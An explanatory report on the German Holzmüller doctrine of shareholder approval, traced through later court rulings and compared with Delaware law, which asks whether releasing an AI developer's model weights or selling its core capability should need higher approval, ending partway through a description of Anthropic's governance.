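# The Holzmüller doctrine and higher approval for releasing or selling an AI developer's most capable model

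## Who decides what in a company, and which decisions about AI models are at issue

The Holzmüller doctrine is a rule of German company law that requires the managers of a stock corporation to put certain fundamental decisions to a shareholder vote, even though no statute lists those decisions. Germany's Federal Court of Justice established the rule in 1982, in a case about a company that had moved its most valuable business into a subsidiary, and later courts narrowed it. A vote that the doctrine requires is called a Holzmüller approval.

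Companies that develop AI models also make decisions that can reshape the company, and some of those decisions have large effects outside it. The question is whether the board should need higher approval, meaning consent from a body above those who normally decide, before it releases the company's most capable model, hands over the model's weights or sells the capability its business depends on. (Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever holds them can run and alter it.) One answer is that the board should decide alone. A second is that courts should apply a general test, and a third is that the company should write down in advance which decisions need consent. A fourth is that shareholders are the wrong people to ask, and that a trust, a foundation or a public authority should hold the veto instead.

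This report examines whether Holzmüller can be applied to AI by analogy. No court is known to have done so. One weakness of the analogy is that the German judges were protecting shareholders from their own managers, whereas much of the worry about a powerful model concerns people who own no shares. How far the analogy holds depends on who decides what in a company.

### Three bodies in a German company

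A German stock corporation has a management board (*Vorstand*), a supervisory board and a shareholders' meeting, and the *Stock Corporation Act* (1965) gives each separate tasks. Under section 76, the management board runs the company "on its own responsibility". It does not take orders on ordinary business from the shareholders or the supervisory board.

The other board is the supervisory board (*Aufsichtsrat*), which appoints the members of the management board for at most five years at a time and oversees their work. It can dismiss a member early only for grave cause, such as gross dereliction of duty or a vote of no confidence by the shareholders. Nobody may sit on both boards, as Daimler Truck, a listed German truck maker, explains in its account of its own governance. In companies that fall under the co-determination laws, some members of the supervisory board represent the employees,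 so the board is not simply the shareholders' agent.

The supervisory board may not take over management, but Section 111 gives it something close to a veto. Either the by-laws or the supervisory board itself must name types of transaction that the management board may carry out only with the supervisory board's consent. If a German AI developer put "publishing the weights of a model" on that list, the management board would need consent before publishing. If the supervisory board refused, the management board could ask the shareholders to overrule the refusal, which would take three quarters of the votes cast. German companies can therefore already require higher approval for such a decision without relying on Holzmüller.

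The shareholders act together in the general meeting (*Hauptversammlung*). Section 119 lists what they decide: among other things, they elect their members of the supervisory board, decide how the profits are used, raise or reduce the company's capital and dissolve the company. Running the business is not on the list. The general meeting may decide matters of management only if the management board asks it to, and read literally, the law never requires the board to ask. The 1982 ruling turned this permission to ask into a duty for a small class of grave decisions.

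Members of a management board sometimes have a selfish reason to ask the general meeting for approval even when they do not have to. Under section 93, a member who acts on a lawful resolution of the general meeting owes the company no compensation if the decision goes wrong. Approval by the supervisory board does not give this protection.

Under section 82, nobody can restrict the management board's power to represent the company towards outsiders. Limits from the by-laws, the supervisory board or the general meeting bind the board members only in their relationship to the company. If the board signs a contract without the consent it needed, it has breached its duty, but the other party normally keeps the contract. Because a missing approval normally has only this internal effect, a veto may deter a careful board from signing but does not usually undo a deal signed without consent.

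### What a three-quarters majority is for

Everyday resolutions of the general meeting need only a majority of the votes cast. Structural changes such as amendments of the by-laws, capital increases and mergers need both that majority and at least 75% of the share capital present at the vote (Nolden, Ott and colleagues, 2025, *Shareholders Rights and Shareholder Activism 2025*). Section 179a of the *Stock Corporation Act* sets the same 75% requirement for a contract to transfer all of the company's assets.

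The higher figure is meant to protect a minority. Somebody who buys shares in a company accepts that a majority will choose its supervisory board and spend its profits, but has not agreed to own part of a different company. A three-quarters rule lets holders of slightly more than a quarter of the capital present block such a change. Because only the capital present counts, a smaller share of all the capital can be enough. If holders of 60% of the capital attend, holders of 45% of all the capital can pass the resolution, and holders of a little over 15% can block it.

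### One board in Delaware

Many American companies, including AI developers, are incorporated in the state of Delaware. Under section 141(a), in the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, they have one board of directors instead of two, and it manages the business or directs those who do. As an exception, a company may use its certificate of incorporation, its founding document, to give some of the board's powers to somebody else. It can therefore use the certificate to require a higher approval for releasing a model.

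Delaware stockholders have no general right to overrule the board, but they can usually replace it. Holders of a majority of the shares may remove directors with or without cause, unless the company has staggered the directors' terms or uses certain voting systems. German shareholders cannot remove members of the management board directly. They can pass a vote of no confidence in them and elect shareholder representatives to the supervisory board, which has the power to dismiss them.

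A few transactions do need a stockholder vote in Delaware. The most relevant rule is section 271, in the Delaware Code's *Sale of Assets, Dissolution and Winding Up* subchapter. A company that wants to sell, lease or exchange "all or substantially all" of its assets needs the consent of a majority of the outstanding stock entitled to vote, at a meeting with at least 20 days' notice. Absent stockholders' shares count as outstanding, so they have the same effect as votes against. At a turnout of 60%, more than five sixths of the shares present must be in favour. At any turnout below two thirds, this majority is harder to reach than the German three quarters.

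The company does not need a stockholder vote, though, to move assets into a subsidiary that it wholly owns and controls, unless its certificate of incorporation requires one. The Holzmüller ruling arose from this kind of transfer, which the two systems treat differently.

The board decides everything else, and courts mostly leave its decisions alone under the business judgment rule. *The Delaware Way*, an official State of Delaware guide, describes the rule as a set of presumptions under which a court will not second-guess a decision if most of the directors had no conflicting interest in it and the board acted in good faith and with due care. The rule holds even if the decision turns out to be unwise, and courts typically intervene over a lack of care only when it amounts to gross negligence. A board that read the safety reports on a new model, questioned them and then released the model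 would be hard to challenge in court, even if the model later caused harm.

Germany has a version of the same rule in section 93. Members of the management board breach no duty if, when making a business decision, they could reasonably assume that their information was adequate and that the decision served the company. The burden of proof differs, however, because German board members must prove that they took proper care if this is disputed.

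### Public benefit corporations

Some AI developers are public benefit corporations, a variant of the ordinary Delaware company. A public benefit corporation is still a for-profit company with stockholders, but its certificate of incorporation must name at least one public benefit to promote. Under section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, its directors must balance that benefit against the stockholders' financial interests and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. In an ordinary Delaware company, directors may consider other people's interests only so far as doing so serves the stockholders financially.

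Delaware introduced the public benefit corporation in 2013, but none of its courts ruled on what duties the directors of one owe in a sale of control until July 29, 2026. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues) describes the case, *Drakes Landing*, as the first direct guidance on the form. Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) gives the facts. MPower Financing, which helps international students pay for their studies, was running short of cash and agreed to a rescue that allowed two lenders to raise their stake from about 25% to about 85%. Other stockholders sued, arguing mainly that the committee of directors that approved the deal had not looked hard enough for a better offer.

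The court dismissed the claims. Directors of an ordinary company who sell control must seek the best value reasonably available for the stockholders, a duty known as *Revlon* after a 1986 case. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that this duty cannot apply where the statute requires directors to balance several interests. He left open whether courts might still examine such a sale more closely than an everyday decision, because a safe harbour in section 365 settled the matter. Under that section, directors who balance those interests have done their duty if they informed themselves, had no personal stake in the outcome and did not make a choice every sensible person would reject. The plaintiffs had complained only about the price.

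The board of an AI developer organized as a public benefit corporation could turn down the highest bid for its technology because the bidder looked reckless, and cite the statute as its justification. It could also accept that bid after an informed and disinterested look at all three interests. The people the mission is supposed to help cannot sue, since section 365 gives them no claim on the directors. Only stockholders can enforce the balancing duty, and only if together they hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. The public benefit form therefore widens what a board may take into account without putting anyone above the board.

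### Three decisions about a model

The word "release" covers two quite different acts, and one model went through both of them in the autumn of 2026.

The first is to offer the model as a hosted service. The developer keeps the weights on machines it controls, and customers send requests and get answers. On October 23 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* presents as its most capable open-weight model in its size class. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that customers could already use the model through Moonshot's programming interface, at $2 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $10 per million output tokens, while the weights were still to come. The testing firm Artificial Analysis scored the model at 55, second only to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58.

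A developer can largely undo a hosted release. It can switch the service off, bar a customer, or add a filter within a day of seeing a problem. But it can't undo what people have already done with the model or take back the answers they saved.

The other act is handing over the model's weights, either to a single recipient, such as a customer or a buyer, or to the public for anyone to download. Moonshot had promised to publish its weights by November 4, twelve days after the hosted release. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on November 5 that they were on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, for others to run independently. Of the three decisions, publication is the only one that nobody can reverse, because Moonshot could delete the files from the site but not from the computers of people who had copied them. Any precaution therefore has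 to come before publication. Moonshot cut hacking data before releasing the weights, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. A private handover is easier to reverse because a contract can oblige the recipient to delete the weights afterwards, though the developer may have trouble checking that no copy survives.

The remaining decision is to sell the developer's core capability or license it exclusively. Core capability means the software, methods and people that enable the company to build its models. An exclusive licence can come close to a sale even though the developer keeps the title, because the developer promises not to let anyone but the licensee use the technology, and sometimes not to use it itself.

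A recent deal shows how blurred the line between a licence and a sale can be. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory*, reported that the chipmaker Nvidia was paying the AI developer Poolside $6 billion to license its model-building software and hire 109 of its staff. The letter about the deal stated clearly that it was not an acquisition. After such a deal, the seller still exists as a company but has lost much of what made it valuable. The parties can often reverse the deal in law, because licences can end and companies can buy things back. But the staff have new jobs and the buyer has learned how the software works, so a legal reversal would recover only part of what the seller gave up.

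### Open tests and fixed triggers

A rule that requires higher approval needs a way to identify the decisions it covers. An open test describes those decisions in general words, such as "fundamental" or "substantial", and courts decide case by case what the words cover. A fixed trigger is an event or number, listed in advance, that anyone can check before the company acts.

Company law has both. Delaware's "substantially all" is an open test. The statute doesn't define the phrase, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2022) notes in its guide, so judges have defined it. They ask whether the assets are "quantitatively vital to the operation of the corporation" and whether the sale is out of the ordinary and substantially affects the company's existence and purpose. If a Delaware company had made Poolside's deal, its lawyers would have had to guess how a judge would rule, first of all on whether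 a licence counts as a sale, lease or exchange.

Section 111b of the *Stock Corporation Act* sets a fixed threshold instead. If a listed German company deals with a related party, such as its own parent company, it generally needs the supervisory board's prior consent once the value exceeds 1.5% of its fixed and current assets, counting earlier deals with the same party in that financial year. For a company with €10 billion of such assets, an accountant can calculate the threshold as €150 million. An AI developer could use either kind of rule for its models. It could require higher approval for "any release that fundamentally changes the company's position", which is an open test, or for "any publication of the weights of a model that scores above 80% on a named hacking evaluation", which is a fixed trigger.

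## What the German courts decided, from Holzmüller to the Cologne case of 2025

J.F. Müller & Sohn AG, the company in the 1982 case, began as a trader and broker of wood. In 1967 it acquired the right to tranship goods in a harbour, and its harbour business grew into a separate division with about 80% of the company's assets. Löbbe's 2004 article *Corporate Groups* describes how the company prepared to split that division off. In 1972 the general meeting amended the by-laws so that the company could set up other enterprises and transfer its business to them "entirely or in parts". The shareholder who later sued had approved the amendment.

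The management board then transferred the harbour business to a wholly owned subsidiary of J.F. Müller & Sohn without first asking the general meeting.

The plaintiff held shares with a nominal value of DM 250,000 out of DM 3.2 million, or about 7.8%. He alleged that the board had moved the harbour business so that the subsidiary could issue new shares and leave out the parent's minority shareholders. He asked the courts to declare the transfer void or, failing that, to order the business returned to the parent. If neither was granted, he wanted the parent to obtain its general meeting's approval for every decision that needed a three-quarters majority in the subsidiary.

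### Why the management board should have asked

In its ruling of February 25, 1982, the Federal Court of Justice found no written rule that required a vote. Section 119 of the *Stock Corporation Act* does not mention such transfers, and the court expressly refused to apply the rule on transfers of all assets, now section 179a, by analogy. The by-laws, as amended in 1972, allowed the company to hand over its business.

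The judges instead based the duty on the management board's freedom to put management questions to the general meeting. They held that the board no longer has a choice, and must ask the meeting, when a decision interferes so deeply with the shareholders' membership rights, and with the economic interest their shares represent, that the board cannot reasonably assume it may decide alone. The harbour transfer was such a decision because it touched the core of the company's business, included its most valuable part and fundamentally changed the structure of the enterprise. The judges accepted that founding subsidiaries and giving them capital is usually the board's job, but thought this transfer went far beyond ordinary management.

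The judges thought the transfer had weakened the shareholders' position, even though their company still wholly owned the harbour business, now through a subsidiary. Their reason was that important decisions about the harbour had moved out of the parent along with the assets. German lawyers use the term mediatisation for the influence shareholders lose when a business moves from their company into a subsidiary that management controls for them.

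An issue of new shares shows how mediatisation works. Before the transfer, J.F. Müller & Sohn would have raised capital for the harbour by issuing its own shares. The general meeting would have had to approve the issue, and existing shareholders would normally have had the right to subscribe. After the transfer, the subsidiary could issue shares instead, and the parent's management board would cast the votes of the parent, its only shareholder. If the board had let outsiders take half of the subsidiary, the plaintiff's indirect stake in the harbour business would have fallen from 7.8% to 3.9% without any vote by the parent's shareholders. The board, not the general meeting, would also vote on how much of the subsidiary's profit to pay out to the parent.

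### Why the transfer stood, and what the plaintiff won

The board had breached its duty, but the harbour business stayed in the subsidiary because, under section 82, the unwritten duty to ask the shareholders had only internal effect. The judges allowed an exception where the board blatantly abused its power and the other party could recognise the abuse.

The plaintiff did not get the business moved back either. The court held that a shareholder can in principle sue when a board bypasses the general meeting, either to stop the measure or to restore the earlier position. But the shareholder has to sue without undue delay, and this one had waited about three years. As a guide, the judges pointed to the one-month period for challenging resolutions of the general meeting.

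He did win a say over what happened next. Before the subsidiary raised new equity, the court held, J.F. Müller & Sohn had to get its own general meeting's approval, with the same majority that the subsidiary needed. A capital increase in the subsidiary could water down the value of the parent's shares and make the shareholders' subscription rights worthless. The judges named other steps in the subsidiary that called for the same approval:

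- a contract that ties the subsidiary to another enterprise
- the admission of outside shareholders
- a transfer of all the subsidiary's assets
- the winding-up of the subsidiary

The judges refused, however, to give the parent's shareholders a vote on every subsidiary decision that needed a three-quarters majority, as the plaintiff wanted, because this would have left the board too little power to run the group. They also remarked that the general meeting might have no say over later steps if it had approved the original transfer with the majority needed to amend the by-laws. A board that gets this majority at the start may therefore avoid later votes.

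### How the Gelatine rulings narrowed the duty

The 1982 ruling left open how important a business had to be before the board must ask shareholders for approval, and how large a majority was then needed. Lower courts followed the ruling for two decades without settling either point. Austria's Supreme Court adopted the doctrine in 1996. Scholars proposed thresholds between 10% and 50%, using different measures. On April 26, 2004, the senate of the Federal Court of Justice that had decided Holzmüller took up both questions in two largely identical judgments, known as *Gelatine I* and *Gelatine II*.

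The defendant in both cases was Deutsche Gelatine-Fabriken Stoess AG, which produced and sold gelatine, partly through subsidiaries. In 1998 its management board placed two wholly owned subsidiaries, one Swedish and one English, under a third, a German company called Gelita, without consulting the general meeting. When a shareholder objected, the board asked for approval in 2000 and got about 70% of the votes. *Gelatine II* concerned a plan to move a 49% stake in a partnership into a wholly owned subsidiary for tax reasons. This time the board asked beforehand. Holders of 66.4% of the capital present voted in favour and 30.02% against.

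The opponents argued both times that the board had needed a three-quarters majority and had therefore lost the vote. The company's by-laws required only a simple majority wherever the law allowed one. In the 2000 vote, shareholders cast 905,519 votes, about 271,800 of them against the restructuring. The board therefore had a simple majority but was roughly 45,000 votes short of three quarters.

The judges first considered whether the restructurings had in effect changed the by-laws, because the written law already required a three-quarters majority for such a change. They found no such change, because the by-laws allowed the company to take stakes in other enterprises and group them under common control, and it was up to the board to decide at which level of the group to hold them.

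The judges then restated the unwritten duty, which arises when the board stays within its formal powers and the wording of the by-laws, but its decision affects the shareholders' rights and the value of their investment almost as strongly as amending the by-laws would. This test is stricter than the one in 1982, when the judges asked what a board could reasonably assume. Amending the by-laws is a core power of the general meeting, so the 2004 wording ties the unwritten duty to something the shareholders already control.

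According to the judges, the duty is meant to secure the shareholders' influence when the board moves important parts of the business into subsidiaries. It is also meant to protect them against fundamental decisions that would lastingly reduce the value of their shares.

The court agreed with the opponents on mediatisation, holding that it can occur even when the board only moves a subsidiary down a level. Before the restructuring, the parent's management board had controlled the Swedish company directly. Afterwards, the directors of Gelita stood between that board and the Swedish company, and they owed their position to that board. This put the shareholders one step further from the Swedish company's management and profits.

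The opponents lost because the businesses were too small. The judges held that an exception to the statutory division of powers is justified only if the business affected is about as important to the company as the harbour had been to J.F. Müller & Sohn. In *Gelatine I* they compared the balance sheet total, the nominal equity, the revenue and the pre-tax income. The highest figure was 30%, which they called "far below" the necessary level. In *Gelatine II* the stake contributed less than a quarter of the group's pre-tax income. The judges also checked whether the partnership played a special key role in the group and found no evidence that it did. Their checking suggests that a business could matter more than its accounts show. This would help anyone applying the test to a model's weights, which may have a low book value even if the whole company depends on them.

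### The legal basis and the majority

The court also revised its explanation of where the duty comes from. This has practical consequences, because the legal basis affects how large a majority the board needs and whether a deal without approval is valid. Most scholars had rejected the 1982 explanation. They preferred an analogy with all the provisions under which shareholders vote on amendments of the by-laws and on structural changes. The possible explanations lead to different results:

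| Legal basis | Majority needed | Effect on outsiders of a missing approval |
|---|---|---|
| The board's power to consult the general meeting under section 119, as in Holzmüller | Simple majority of the votes cast | The deal is normally valid |
| Analogy with the statutory votes on structural changes, as most scholars proposed | Three quarters of the capital present | The deal is void |
| Judge-made rule that combines the two, as in Gelatine | Three quarters of the capital present | The deal is normally valid |

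The judges found neither of the older explanations fully convincing. They kept the internal effect of the 1982 approach and adopted the scholarly analogy's comparison with votes that the statute already requires. They openly called the result a development of the law by the court.

The judges required a three-quarters majority because they reasoned that if a decision comes so close to amending the by-laws that the board must ask for the shareholders' approval, the shareholders should have the protection they would get for an amendment. A company cannot lower this majority, even if its by-laws provide for simple majorities throughout or allow it to operate through subsidiaries. As Löbbe points out, the doctrine therefore protects minority shareholders as well as separating the powers of the board from those of the general meeting.

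The court agreed with the gelatine company's opponents that a Holzmüller approval requires a three-quarters majority. They lost both cases because neither restructuring was important enough to need such an approval.

### A threshold in all but name

The test still has no formal threshold. The judges cited the scholars' percentages, held that they could not justify an exception to the statute, and declined to list the decisions that need approval. But they made the harbour business, whose size is known, the standard for comparison. Löbbe concluded that a vote comes into question only at about 80%. Böffel's *Bedarf der Vorstand einer AG zum Erwerb eines Unternehmens der Zustimmung*, an article he wrote as a law student in 2016, puts the range at 75% to 80% of the company's assets. Rödl & Partner's *Unwritten general meeting responsibilities of German stock corporations in the M&A context* (2024),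 a law firm's short guide, gives 70% to 80% of total assets. A German board whose restructuring affects 40% of the business can therefore be fairly confident that it does not need shareholder approval.

It is less clear what the 80% should be a percentage of. Löbbe advised boards to look at the value of the business, the balance sheet total, the equity, the revenue and the number of employees, because the court had not chosen among them. Accounts of the original case also differ. Löbbe describes the harbour division as about 80% of the company's assets, whereas Schulz and Pikulska (2025), in *Holzmüller Doctrine in International Corporations (Part I)*, give about 80% of total sales. The choice of measure could decide a case about a young business, which can easily bring in most of a group's revenue while holding few of its assets. The Gelatine judges did not have to choose, because the Swedish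 subsidiary fell short on every measure they used.

The decision must also cut deeply into the shareholders' rights, however large the business involved. In both Holzmüller and Gelatine, the court looked to the mediatisation to decide this. Suppose that one division accounts for 85% of a company on every measure. The management board needs Holzmüller approval to move the division into a new subsidiary. If the division is already in a subsidiary, the board can move it to another subsidiary on the same level without a vote, because the shareholders are no further from the business than before. Rödl & Partner writes that a mediatisation effect "must always be assumed" at 70% to 80%, but its guide exempts such transfers between subsidiaries, so the firm cannot mean that size alone decides.

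Most scholars also refused to extend the doctrine to other weighty management decisions, such as a new strategy or a large speculative transaction. According to Löbbe, they accepted that these can greatly affect the value of the shares but objected that informing the shareholders in advance would be impractical. They also understood Holzmüller as protecting shareholders' existing rights rather than giving them new ones. On that reading, the doctrine does not cover the release of a new model, however much money is at stake, because the developer keeps its business and no subsidiary comes between the shareholders and the model.

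### Delisting, a separate line of cases

For about a decade the Federal Court of Justice also required a shareholder vote on delisting, for a different reason. Ingram Macrotron AG wanted to take its shares off two German stock exchanges, and its general meeting had authorised the management board to apply for this. A minority shareholder challenged the resolution, complaining among other things that it set no time limit and lacked an objective justification.

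In its *Macrotron* ruling of November 25, 2002, the court held that a delisting needed the general meeting's approval, although again no statute said so. It expressly declined to apply Holzmüller, reasoning that a delisting does not change the company's internal structure, mediatise the shareholders' influence or dilute their holdings. It relied instead on the property guarantee in Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, which in its view protected a share's market value and the chance to sell the share on the exchange at any time. The court required only a simple majority and did not explain why.

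Most commentators thought a delisting was a structural change after all and should have needed a three-quarters majority. Löbbe worried that Macrotron might become a way round the limits the court set in Gelatine, because those limits did not apply to a duty with a constitutional basis. He hoped courts would confine Macrotron to delistings.

In 2012 the Federal Constitutional Court held that a delisting does not, in principle, affect what the guarantee of property protects. This removed the basis of *Macrotron*, and in 2013 the Federal Court of Justice abandoned the requirement of a shareholder vote on delisting in its *Frosta* decision. Rödl & Partner now counts delistings and initial public offerings among the measures that need no shareholder approval, unless the company combines them with a step that does, such as a capital increase.

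The episode shows how firmly the German courts have tied Holzmüller to influence inside the company. A delisting can hurt shareholders badly by making it hard to sell their shares at a good price, but the judges did not think the doctrine covered this kind of harm.

### Do sales count?

Holzmüller and Gelatine both concerned businesses that stayed within the group. Some scholars argued that selling the company's main business to an outsider should need shareholder approval just as a transfer into a subsidiary does, because the shareholders lose all influence over the business, which seems worse than having their influence mediatised. But after a sale there is no subsidiary in which the board could exercise the shareholders' former rights. The company has money instead of a business, and the shareholders have the same rights in the company as before.

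The two purposes that the court named in Gelatine support different answers here. A sale for cash does not move anything down into a subsidiary, so the concern about mediatisation hardly arises. But the court also wanted to protect shareholders against a lasting loss in the value of their shares, which a sale of the main business at a poor price could cause. Löbbe considered the question open in 2004. Twenty years later Rödl & Partner wrote that the case law was still developing and that the Federal Court of Justice had not decided the question.

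In the firm's view, even the sale of a smaller part of the business might need approval if the resulting change in the company's structure restricted the shareholders' rights to a similar degree. Selling a small stake in a subsidiary can also amount to mediatisation if the buyer gets extensive rights in a shareholders' agreement. For example, a 10% investor with a veto over the subsidiary's budget could limit the influence of the parent's shareholders more than a silent investor with 30%.

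Statute already requires a shareholder vote on some of the largest sales. Section 179a covers a sale of "all assets", but courts do not take that phrase literally. According to Rödl & Partner, it is enough that only insignificant assets remain and that the company can no longer pursue the object stated in its by-laws. If a sale or another measure makes that object impossible to pursue, the company also has to amend the by-laws, which requires a separate vote. The wording of the by-laws can therefore matter. A German company whose stated object was to develop AI models would probably need a vote before selling everything it used to develop them, but it might not if its stated object was to provide software and services of any kind.

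### Commerzbank's purchase of Dresdner Bank

Shareholders have also gone to court over a purchase. In 2008 Commerzbank, one of Germany's largest banks, agreed to buy its rival Dresdner Bank. It planned to acquire all of Dresdner's shares in several steps and then merge Dresdner into Commerzbank. The management board carried out the plan without asking the general meeting, and Commerzbank shareholders sued.

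Böffel reports that the regional court in Frankfurt sided with the shareholders at the end of 2009. The court held that a purchase needs approval if it substantially changes the structure of the enterprise, particularly if it massively increases the company's debt relative to its equity. Nobody disputed that this purchase had done so.

The higher regional court in Frankfurt reversed the decision. It held that the general meeting in principle has no unwritten power over purchases of shareholdings, even those costing several billion euros. If the by-laws contain a general permission for the company to acquire holdings, the management board decides alone, whatever percentage of the other company it buys. The Federal Court of Justice then refused to hear a further appeal.

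Böffel takes the refusal as confirmation of the result. Rödl & Partner is more cautious. It says purchases are generally unproblematic if they fit the company's object, but recommends checking each case, especially when the buyer borrows to pay. The cautious reading seems better, because a refusal to hear an appeal leaves the lower court's judgment in place but is weaker authority than a full judgment such as Gelatine, in which the judges set out the rule themselves.

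Scholars disagree about how a purchase affects shareholders. Those who want a shareholder vote argue that the company exchanges resources it controlled directly for a shareholding that its own shareholders can influence only indirectly. Their opponents reply that the company gains a business without losing one. They see money only as something to exchange for a means of production, such as a factory or a harbour, and not as a means of production itself.

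Böffel sides with the first group, though he concedes part of the reply. He compares a transfer to a subsidiary to cutting off more than three quarters of a cake and moving it out of the shareholders' reach. After a purchase, the original cake is still there, but the new business does not become part of it. The shareholders gain only indirect access to a different cake, and the company has paid for that access with its cash. Since a company without cash will fail as surely as one without production plants, he sees no economic reason to treat the two cases differently.

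The comparison works less well for an ordinary purchase than for a very large one. Companies spend cash all the time, and if every large payment counted as a loss of influence, the general meeting would have a say over new factories too. Böffel limits his argument to cash purchases that give the company actual control of the target and fit within its by-laws. He also makes a more precise point, that such a purchase can weaken the rights the buying company's shareholders normally have to help decide how their company uses its profits and to subscribe to new shares. When a large part of the group's earnings comes from a subsidiary the company has bought, the management board controls how much of those earnings reaches the parent and who may subscribe to the subsidiary's new shares. The plaintiff in Holzmüller had likewise feared being left out when a subsidiary issued new shares, which can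 happen whether the company set up the subsidiary or bought it.

The Frankfurt appeal judges rejected this parallel, and no higher court has ruled on the point in detail. A German AI developer would therefore probably not need Holzmüller approval to buy a rival for cash.

### The Cologne case

The most recent major dispute closely resembled Holzmüller. A German parent company wholly owned a US subsidiary that brought in about 80% of the group's sales. Schulz and Pikulska, who describe the case, do not name the parties. In December 2020 the parent's management board, voting the parent's shares in the subsidiary, gave the subsidiary authorised capital. This is advance permission to issue new shares without another shareholder decision. The board did not announce the change publicly, and the only public trace was the subsidiary's amended articles, filed in an electronic register.

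From then on the subsidiary could sell new shares to outsiders without further action by the parent. Unlike German law, the law of the American state in question did not give existing shareholders a right to subscribe.

In July 2021 the parent announced that the subsidiary planned to go public. The parent's largest shareholder then demanded a general meeting to vote on the plan and a special audit of what the board had done in December 2020. The management board refused, and the shareholder also failed to get the meeting through the local court. In October the management and supervisory boards approved the flotation. The subsidiary went public in November and later issued more shares, some of them in a private placement. These issues eventually cut the parent's stake from 100% to 4.5%.

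The shareholder sued in mid-December 2021. She asked the court to declare that the two boards had acted unlawfully in October, arguing that the capital increase had needed a Holzmüller approval. The regional court in Cologne agreed. It could rely on the 1982 ruling, in which the Federal Court of Justice had said that a capital increase in an important subsidiary requires approval from the parent's general meeting.

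The higher regional court in Cologne reversed that decision on June 26, 2025, holding that the shareholder had forfeited her right to sue. The court treated the grant of authorised capital in December 2020 as the decisive step because it had enabled the subsidiary to do everything that followed. The shareholder should have challenged that grant promptly once she learned of the planned flotation in July 2021. The court took the one-month period for challenging resolutions as a guide, as judges had in 1982, and she had waited about five months. Her demand for a general meeting did not give her more time to sue.

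Her challenge to the October approvals also failed. By then the parent had already done everything necessary, and the subsidiary could go public on its own. In the judges' view, the approvals had no legal effect of their own unless the boards had a duty to stop the flotation. They might have had such a duty if the grant of December 2020 was unlawful because it lacked a Holzmüller approval. But the court did not examine whether the grant was unlawful, because the shareholder had not challenged it in time.

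There are good reasons to doubt the outcome. Schulz and Pikulska explain that a right to sue is forfeited only if the other side could legitimately trust that the claimant would no longer use it. They question whether this board could have had such trust, since the company's largest shareholder had demanded a general meeting and an audit soon after the announcement. The Federal Court of Justice has also rejected forfeiture in similar cases. However, the shareholder had cited Holzmüller in her demand for a meeting, so she evidently knew the legal argument months before she sued. She replied that she had taken the October approvals to be the decision that allowed the capital increase.

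Schulz and Pikulska suggest a clearer starting point for the time limit on suing. For authorised capital in the parent itself, some scholars count from the general meeting at which the management board reports on how it used the capital, because shareholders may not hear of the decision earlier. If the same rule applied to subsidiaries, the time limit would start only once the board had told its shareholders what it had done, and filing a document in a foreign register would not be enough. But the company and its new investors might have to wait many months to learn whether anyone would sue.

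The Cologne judges allowed an appeal because the case is important for the development of the law, and the shareholder has appealed to the Federal Court of Justice (II ZR 119/25). No ruling is known as of early December 2026. If the court upholds the forfeiture, it need not decide whether the management board should have asked its shareholders in December 2020. If it overturns the forfeiture, the German courts will have to decide whether a board needs Holzmüller approval before it authorises a foreign subsidiary to issue shares, or only when the subsidiary issues them.

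## Who approves releases and sales at the leading AI developers

None of the leading American AI developers is known to need a shareholder vote before it releases a model. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the chief executive normally decides, and a mission body has a say under certain conditions. A mission body is a trust, foundation or committee with formal power in a company, whose duty is to the company's stated purpose rather than to investors' returns. Sales and mergers need approval from the board of directors and often from the shareholders.

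Some of the documents that contain these rules are harder to change than others. A company can change its certificate of incorporation only by a formal vote, and it cannot change an agreement with a public authority on its own, but it can change an internal safety policy much more easily. Most of the rules on who approves a release are in internal policies. The certificates mainly determine who chooses the directors.

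### Who elects Anthropic's board

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is a Delaware public benefit corporation with a single board of seven seats. It first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Before selling shares to the public in the United States, a company must file a detailed description of itself. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, describes five classes of stock.

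One of these classes consists of a single share held by the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes it as an independent body of five people with no financial interest in the company. The share has no claim on profits and no vote on general matters, but it lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the directors. Citing the final prospectus, Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) reports that the trust elects four of the seven directors and that one of those four seats needs an additional approval.

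A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds another single share. This share also has no claim on profits, but it carries 50.1% of the vote on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Investors who bought ordinary shares in the public offering hold the other 49.9%, so the founders can fill those three seats even if every other stockholder votes against them. Amazon and Google together own 28% of Anthropic's stock, but their class of stock has no vote on general matters.

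The founders' votes no longer depend on how much of the company they own. According to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), each founder could give away 98% of their shares and still have a say over the founders' 50.1% of the votes. If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to use that 50.1%, the votes are split in the same proportions as the ordinary stockholders' votes. For example, if ordinary stockholders split 60 to 40 on a proposal while the founders are deadlocked, the founders' 50.1% also splits 60 to 40, and the public stockholders in effect decide the outcome.

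The founders lose their share once fewer than three of them have remained in their company for 90 days. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, the board will then divide into three groups of directors who serve staggered three-year terms. A hostile investor would therefore need more than one annual election to replace the stockholder-elected directors. The trust's share has no expiry date.

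The trust's right to elect four of the seven directors gives it a majority only if it fills all four seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer loops, found one of the four vacant in early October, five months after a director resigned. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. His side would therefore have won a vote split between the two groups.

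### What the trust is told and what it must approve

The trustees influence Anthropic mainly by choosing directors and giving advice. The S-1 expressly denies them any authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

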